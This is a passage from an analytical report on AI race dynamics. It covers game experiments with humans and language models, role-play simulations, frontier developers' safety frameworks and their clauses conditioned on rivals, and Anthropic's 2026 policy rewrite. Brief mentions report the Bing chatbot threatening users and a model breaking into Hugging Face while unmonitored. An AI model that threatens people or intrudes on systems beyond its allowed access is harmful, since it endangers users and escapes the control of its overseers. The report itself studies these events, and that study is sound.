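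Fernández Domingos and Han report that many participants chose Unsafe in the first round and later adapted to their opponent. A player who opens with Unsafe is not defecting, because the players have not yet established any shared restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han do not report how often a player broke a run of joint Safe play, how the partner responded, or how often the pair returned to Safe.

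The paper's regressions provide indirect evidence about how players reply to an opponent's move. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe as when the opponent had played Safe. The reported standard error implies a range of 1.3 to 2.7 for the true figure. This is the paper's most consistent finding, and it suggests that unsafe play spreads from one player to the other.

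Some of that association may arise because some pairs consist of two habitual risk-takers, whose Unsafe moves will tend to follow each other's even if neither player is responding to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model allows for such differences between pairs. In that model, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, which falls just short of statistical significance.

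That model also gives rough estimates of what players do after one of them breaks away from Safe. In a typical pair that is level and has just played a Safe round together, each player chooses Unsafe next a little over 60 per cent of the time. If one of them has just played Unsafe against a Safe partner, the partner chooses Unsafe next nearly 70 per cent of the time, and the player who broke away does so about half the time. Both would then play Safe in the next round only about one time in six. These are estimates from a fitted model, not counts of what happened, and pairs differed widely, but they suggest that joint restraint was fragile even when neither player had just played Unsafe.

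The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Part of the difficulty is that people who often play Unsafe tend to get ahead by doing so, which can hide any effect a lead has in making them more cautious. An experimenter could isolate the effect of position by giving randomly chosen players a head start, but Fernández Domingos and Han started everyone level.

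Players who opened with Unsafe had about 1.3 times other players' odds of choosing it later. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and is only marginally significant, once the analysis adjusts for the opponent's moves and the state of the race. Opening with Unsafe may make a player more likely to choose it again, or it may simply reflect an existing tendency to choose it.

### Four simple strategies

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which each player follows one of four rules:

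- Always Safe never takes a risk.
- Always Unsafe takes one in every round.
- Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move.

The evolutionary model simulates a population of 100 players. Players sometimes compare their earnings with another player's and may copy that player's rule, so rules that earn more spread. Occasionally, a player switches rules at random. When earnings strongly influence copying, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the rule that starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent dominates at 60 per cent, and Conditionally Safe dominates at 90 per cent.

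Always Safe does not survive at any of the three levels, because a player who defects only once and then copies its Safe opponent stays half a step ahead to the end. In this model, players can exploit unconditional restraint, but restraint combined with a readiness to retaliate can last if the danger is great enough.

Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90 per cent because it comes second, which is less encouraging. Over nine rounds against an opponent that always plays Unsafe, it plays Safe once and Unsafe eight times, finishes half a step behind, and keeps its 16.6 units for certain. The winner's expected payoff is only 11.8 units, because it will probably lose everything. Coming second is better in this game because a setback harms only the winner. If a company lost control of a dangerous AI, its rivals and everyone else could be harmed too. This is the largest difference between the experiment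 and the risk it is meant to represent. Players who endanger only themselves may take more risks than people who could harm strangers, or fewer than executives whose companies would not bear most of the damage.

The model also fits the data less closely than it first appears to. When earnings strongly influence which rules are copied, it predicts Unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 per cent of decisions at the three risk levels, whereas people played Unsafe about 60 per cent of the time at every level. To match them, Fernández Domingos and Han had to weaken the influence of earnings so far that a rule worth 20 units more than another is copied only 55 per cent of the time. If all four rules were equally common, half of all moves in a nine-round race would be Unsafe, so a model with that much noise will come fairly close to 60 per cent whatever drives people's choices.

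### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the human experiment, put language models into the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both studies, so the second is an extension of the first and not an independent check. The seven models were two small OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each played 30 races against a copy of itself.

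Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, and the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

Averages hide how differently the models and people played. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest, which is roughly the best way to play given the payoffs. People barely responded to the risk level, and their play varied far more from person to person. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found people in all eleven, while nearly all the games of each Claude model fell into two. In a separate and admittedly rough sorting of the human players, about half were aggressive starters who tended to reciprocate,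 and 39 per cent were cautious starters.

The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the gap between the players mattered most and the opponent's last move hardly mattered. Instructions could outweigh both factors. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

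The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave their full comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model than most of the others. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison might have done better or worse on it.

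The evidence on races with more than two companies comes only from the two small OpenAI models. In races between three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. GPT-5.4-nano's rates are far above the 54 per cent it showed against a single rival, but the study has no matched two-player races, and the payoffs differ in the larger games. When all companies play Safe, each earns a third of a unit per round in a three-company race, nothing in a four-company race, and loses 0.2 units in a five-company race. If all five stay Safe to the end, each also gets only 20 units of the prize, while a company that switches to Unsafe while the others stay Safe gets all 100. Because the reward for defecting rises with the number of rivals, the effect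 of the number of rivals alone remains unknown.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind (33 per cent of the time in last place, against 20 per cent when leading or tied for the lead). When the prompt made it risk-seeking, the pattern reversed, with 50 per cent in last place and 63 per cent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect a confound that also affects the human data, which is that players who take more risks end up in front.

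Wording also affects how models play one-off games. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each built on a simple game. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, one of which concerned limits on autonomous weapons, the models cooperated 47 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time on average. In another test with six models, adding a trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side increased the share of choices that were best for both sides together by 31 percentage points. This increase may be due as much to the models' habit of following suggestions as to trust in the other player.

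Players facing identical payoffs chose Unsafe anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent of the time, which is evidence against the idea that the structure of a race determines what happens in it. These experiments don't show how a company's board would decide.

### Experts around a table

Simulation exercises are less controlled than experiments, but their players have richer choices and are better informed. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent two states, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides what AI research to pursue. It may keep its actions or its research secret. All teams commit to their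 moves before seeing the others', and a facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds a radically transformative AI, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Four sessions were run for AI companies. When research was public, a race between the companies in the game almost always developed. These companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams made agreements to slow down, but deception was common. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier before the safety research is complete, then secretly continues. The online experiment could not produce defection in this full sense because its players could not make promises or hide their moves.

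Agreements drafted hastily near the end of a session often collapsed within minutes, as the theory of repeated games predicts when players know the end is near. Teams did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. It rests on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they describe what happened "often" or "in most games" without counting it. Players came largely by word of mouth from circles already worried about AI. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. The sessions can therefore show how agreements fail once a race is under way, but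 they are poor evidence that real companies would start one.

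## How AI companies' safety promises came to depend on their rivals

Frontier developers publish rules about when they will hold back. Unlike games or role-play, these documents show what real companies were willing to promise, and anyone can compare them from year to year. Between 2018 and 2025, the role of rivals in these promises reversed. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence first. By April 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each reserved the right to take fewer precautions if a rival was careless.

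### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

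A promise like this makes a race safer if rivals believe it. A laggard that intends to help the leader, unlike the hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, has no reason to take risks to catch up, so the leader can take more precautions.

But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help and how close that rival is to success, so it never has to act if it finds no rival careful enough. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

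OpenAI once presented the clause as a real constraint. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, it cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025, but the clause was still on its website on 24 June 2026.

OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to stop competing with a safer rival, but has given little reason to rely on it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles to guide OpenAI's work and does not mention the promise, although it says OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five principles guide its work. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman did not write that, and he expects periods in which OpenAI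 will have to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Working with a rival is still a much smaller concession than ceasing to compete with it.

### What the companies signed in Seoul

AI companies came closest to a shared written restraint in May 2024, when the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to voluntary commitments (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the same source.

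Each signatory agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, according to the text quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The commitment makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead.

The agreement is weak because each company sets its own risk threshold. Suppose one signatory halts at a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and another at 5 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent risk would stop only the first company, yet both would have kept their word. Either could also raise its threshold before the model was ready. A company can therefore learn little from its rivals' signatures about whether they are still holding back, which is what matters in an assurance game.

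The commitments had some effect. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and Meta and xAI both published their first ones that month. The timing suggests that a joint promise can get companies to act when they had not done so on their own, although meeting a shared deadline is easier than jointly forgoing a model.

### OpenAI's clause for careless rivals

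OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest escape clause. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI will not release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development too. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

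The escape clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- says publicly that it is making the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim

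These limits are real, but the line that critics attacked in April 2025 omits them. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The full clause is looser than that line in one respect, because it applies even if the rival has developed the system but not released it.

The condition about overall risk matters most, and it works poorly if several companies rely on it. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 10 per cent chance of a severe attack, and another company adds an independent 0.5 per cent chance by relaxing its safeguards. That company could fairly call its contribution small. But if ten companies reason this way and each adds the same risk, the chance of an attack rises to about 14 per cent. Keeping safeguards stronger than the careless rival's does not prevent this, because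 all ten could settle just above the industry's lowest standard.

The clause sets out when OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but it also doesn't commit the company to raising them again if the careless developer reforms. By contrast, Conditionally Safe, the strategy that did best when risk was high in Fernández Domingos and Han's model, returns to restraint when the rival does.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the escape clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging that step publicly. A rival's carelessness could therefore make a release look acceptable, and outsiders would see no announcement.

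OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as strengthening the company's requirements, and some of it did. OpenAI had also called the 2023 framework "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023), so nobody could reasonably have taken the rules as fixed. But the company did not make its next revision as early as planned. In April 2025, it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the Astra model as Critical and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's current framework.

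### What other companies promise

Anthropic wrote such a clause before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended some measures to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them, and said that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

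Companies read each other's policies. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI credits Meta with helping to inspire its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and notes that its safety reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP. Amodei expects good practices to spread this way. Escape clauses could spread the same way, though the footnotes do not show that OpenAI took its clause from Anthropic.

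| Company | Document and date | What the company restrains | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Development and release above each company's own risk thresholds | Unconditional |
| OpenAI | Charter, 2018 (still online in June 2026) | Competing with a careful project that is close to AGI | Conditional on a rival's lead |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 (in use in September 2026) | Release at High, development at Critical | Conditional on rivals |
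| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Release when the remaining risk is unacceptable | Unconditional |
| Anthropic | RSP, rewritten February 2026 | Development without adequate safeguards | Conditional on a lead |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Release at set danger levels, and security of the model | Partly conditional on rivals |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Release at high risk, development at critical risk | No explicit condition, but rivals affect the threshold |
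| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Release above set scores on safety tests | Unconditional |

Companies revise these policies often, and later versions of the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI documents may differ from those dated here.

Meta's seemingly unconditional promise depends on its rivals because of how it defines danger. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and that it could not make safe. If a rival has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model is no longer unique, so Meta could go ahead without needing an escape clause. OpenAI avoids this in biology and chemistry by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that a rival's release in 2026 does not change.

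An unconditional promise can also be a weak one. In August 2025 xAI set a target for its model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. The target did not depend on what rivals did, but a company has little need for such an exception when it can easily meet the target.

The law may make it harder for companies to include exceptions for rivals' actions in their safety promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection, whatever its rivals are doing. The same laws apply to those rivals, at least in California and the EU. But the rule mainly covers release, and OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable.

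### ChatGPT and the replies to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The New York Times later reported that some OpenAI executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, so competition may have influenced the release as well as the responses to it.

Google announced a comparable system, LaMDA, in 2021, but let the public try it only in limited tests. In December 2022 its leaders told employees that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up and needed to be more cautious. Within weeks, according to the New York Times, managers had declared a "code red", and a company presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to speed up its safety reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

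Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and saw an opportunity to take search traffic from Google. It launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Ten days later Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because the chatbot had threatened some users and told another user that it loved them.

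Of these episodes, Google's reversal is the best evidence that a rival's actions can make a company less cautious. Google held back its technology for more than a year, then changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes, so it had reason to expect more revenue and less damage to its reputation than before. A company with no rivals might have drawn the same conclusion, though probably less quickly.

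Anthropic also chose not to release an early version of Claude that it had trained by the summer of 2022, partly because it feared speeding up a race. In March 2023 it said it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. This was close to following, since other companies' releases were part of the reason it gave up its restraint.

### Google's weapons pledge

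In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In a post explaining the revised principles, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead.

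They were writing about competition between countries, and did not claim that a rival company had forced Google to abandon the pledge. Google had kept it for more than six years while Microsoft and Amazon worked with the armed forces. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its principles. So a large company can choose to hold back alone for years, even at considerable cost.

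The timing of Google's announcement is about equally consistent with pressure from rivals, the prospect of revenue, and politics. OpenAI had lifted its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to American defence agencies that November. Defence contracts had become more attractive by 2025, and a new president had taken office two weeks before the announcement.

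### The candidates for first defector

People trying to identify who started the race can point to at least four events, and which one they choose depends on what restraint they think was in force at the time.

The earliest possible defection is OpenAI's founding in December 2015. That May, Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should build it first, according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against the company. The founding was a defection only if other researchers had been leaving AGI to Google's DeepMind out of restraint. DeepMind had been pursuing AGI since 2010, and there is no sign that anyone had agreed not to compete with it. A new competitor may still make a race more dangerous even if it breaks no agreement, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

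ChatGPT's release broke a shared restraint only if companies had been withholding chatbots partly because their rivals were. Google and Anthropic did hold back, but Google's stated reasons concerned its own reputation. Meta had also released a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, and a science model, Galactica, two weeks before ChatGPT, though it withdrew Galactica after three days of criticism. If there was a shared restraint, Meta arguably broke it first. More probably, several companies were cautious for separate reasons, and OpenAI's success made caution look like a commercial disadvantage.

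The case against OpenAI's escape clause of April 2025 rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the Seoul commitments were a shared restraint, and that reserving a right to relax safeguards already breaches it. A company that adds an exception to its rules has not yet stopped following them. If adding one were a breach, Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 and Google DeepMind's statement of February 2025 would count as earlier breaches.

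Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 fits the definition better in one respect, because the company withdrew an existing promise while some rivals kept similar ones. OpenAI, for example, still had its rule about halting development at the Critical threshold. But no one has shown that the promises depended on each other. If they did not, each company was restraining itself unilaterally and Anthropic had no shared restraint to defect from, though withdrawing the pledge could still have been wrong.

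### Was competition the cause?

A company that cites its rivals may have been influenced by them, or may be using them as an excuse because competitive pressure sounds more respectable than a desire for money. Companies also do not always regard competition as unwelcome. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

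Revenue is the hardest cause to separate from competition, since a company that loses customers to a rival also loses revenue. The test is what the company would do if it had no rivals. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission with its restructuring as a for-profit business. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, dates the deletion to the 2024 version and jokes that the company can now attend to its need for financial returns. A change of wording proves little about conduct, but a desire for profit explains this one at least as well as fear of a competitor does. If revenue is the main cause, we would expect companies to relax the safeguards that cost them the most sales, even in markets they dominate. If competition is the main cause, we would expect them to relax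 safeguards when their lead shrinks, including those on research that earns nothing yet.

Companies also relax restraints because they come to see a danger as smaller. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry". In a less obvious example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI did not cite rivals as a reason, although the same document contains the escape clause. One could test this kind of explanation by looking for a written risk estimate from before the decision and checking that the company relaxed only the safeguards against the risk it had reassessed.

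A company can leave out a safeguard because it misjudges what a model can do. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Constantin, Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. Haste may have contributed to the mistake, but Pachocki's explanation would hold without it.

Some promises fail because nobody can carry them out. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that it had not yet designed. If such a promise is infeasible, we would expect the company to abandon it as the threshold approaches, even if its rivals are far behind, and its engineers to have reported the difficulty beforehand. OpenAI did not abandon this one. In August 2026 it paused some of its work, the first time it had done so over safety, according to Fortune (2026). *Pacing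 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own account, cites both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities. OpenAI had many competitors at the time, so competition does not always make a company abandon a written restraint.

Technical change can also look like competitive haste. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. OpenAI said it needed faster tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training. Competition and technical change could both explain the shorter reviews. Comparing reviews before routine releases with reviews before releases timed to beat a rival would help show how much of the hurry came from competition.

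Political pressure can weaken or strengthen companies' safety commitments. It may have encouraged Google to drop its weapons pledge, and it has recently pushed OpenAI towards more outside scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its systems, partly to support its commitments under a White House accord. If politics caused these changes, companies in very different competitive positions should change their policies at about the same time, and the same company may behave differently in different jurisdictions.

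Most of this evidence is inside the companies. The most useful records would be minutes and messages from before a decision, showing whether executives discussed a particular rival, a sales forecast, a new risk estimate or a call from an official, and what they planned to do if the rival held back. Some of these records may become public through the lawsuit California brought against OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". To prove that, the state will need evidence of why OpenAI made its decisions.

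## Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training and releasing models that it could not make safe, and gave its rivals' behaviour as the main reason. The change is unusually well documented because Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and several employees publicly defended the rewrite against criticism from people who had taken the old promise seriously.

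### What the old policy promised

The first RSP, of September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each for models of a certain degree of danger. Its central promise, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could build a model before it could meet the matching safety standard. Anthropic retained the promise in its revisions over the next two years. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable.

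Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which the company made much wider in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the change. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. From October 2024 the pledge depended more broadly on rivals' conduct, because the exception applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the reasoning that this would add little to a serious risk that already existed. It would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and put real effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

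### What replaced it

Version 3.0 removed the promise and separated the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision dated 2 April, lists dangerous abilities in a table with both kinds of safeguard for each. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. The recommendations are what it thinks all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

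The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends grows with the danger of the model. For a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which it expects will also meet its recommendation. For a model that could help an expert team make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19, it plans to apply protections of the same strength to more kinds of request. Its recommendation for such a model would probably require level 4 on the think tank RAND's security scale, which means protecting the model from theft by a hostile state.

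Anthropic's most demanding recommendation is for a model that could automate AI research. Developers should show that catastrophe is unlikely to come from a state-backed user, from an insider as senior as the chief executive, or from the model's own goals. Anthropic's own plans, which are much less demanding, are to log and analyse all its critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, and have an outsider review its account of the risks.

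Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with two kinds of document. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and grades itself on them. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must use the Risk Report to compare its safeguards with theirs and list what it did to get governments to act. When that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

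### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the promise to delay. It describes three scenarios:

- Anthropic in the lead: if Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
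- Competitors with strong safety measures: if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- General upleveling: if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

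The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those able to automate AI research. They also do not apply in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race against a careless developer.

| Situation | Policy from October 2024 | Policy from February 2026, for a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it has contained the risk or lost the lead |
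| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival is careless | May lower its safeguards if this adds little risk | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |

The bottom row may matter most in practice, because rivals train their models in private. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Williams and Freund write that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them only if rivals do the same or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

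"Strong evidence" about "all competitors" is also a high standard. If it means 90 per cent confidence, and there are four such competitors deciding independently, Anthropic would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each one. With the payoffs used earlier to illustrate the assurance game, a developer would do better to hold back once it was 84 per cent sure of each.

Later revisions have not restored the pledge. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification, since it had been free to pause all along. At the end of April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

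Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, changed the automated-research threshold, on which the promises to delay depend. According to its changelog, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other things slow it down. The promises may therefore take effect later than they would have before.

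The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's AI-written summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part concerns automated research, Anthropic's lead over its rivals and how careful they are now determine whether it has to delay.

### The argument from rivals

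Anthropic presents the change as the answer to a collective action problem. Its argument has four steps:

1. The danger that AI poses to society depends on what all developers do, not on any one of them.
2. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others go on without them, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The developer that paused can no longer do safety research or benefit the public, so the world may end up less safe.
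4. A developer should therefore not promise to hold back regardless of what the others do.

The third step is the least certain. A company can do much safety research on the models it already has. Its rivals may also slow down when it does, since followers learn from the leader, as Gan assumes in his scenario of a paused race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that insists on complete safety can make disaster less likely even though it loses the race.

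Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but considers that situation likely enough to prepare for. The October 2024 exception already covered it. If a rival had raced ahead without safeguards, Anthropic could have lowered its own without breaking its pledge. The argument therefore explains why Anthropic wanted an exception, but not why it also had to give up the pledge.

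Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, put the case more bluntly to Time. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Futurism, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time also reported that Amodei and the board had approved the change unanimously, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

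Kaplan defended a narrower position than the one Anthropic adopted. In a longer extract from the interview, which thezvi reproduces, he describes a scenario in which others are going ahead and Anthropic is "not actually contributing any additional risk". The old exception covered only something like that scenario. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not promise to wait if a careless rival is close behind, even if Anthropic would be the first to cross a dangerous threshold and would add greatly to the risk.

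### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence of it the same day. He had helped devise the idea of RSPs in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial as well as a professional interest in Anthropic's success. His reasons have less to do with rivals than Kaplan's do.

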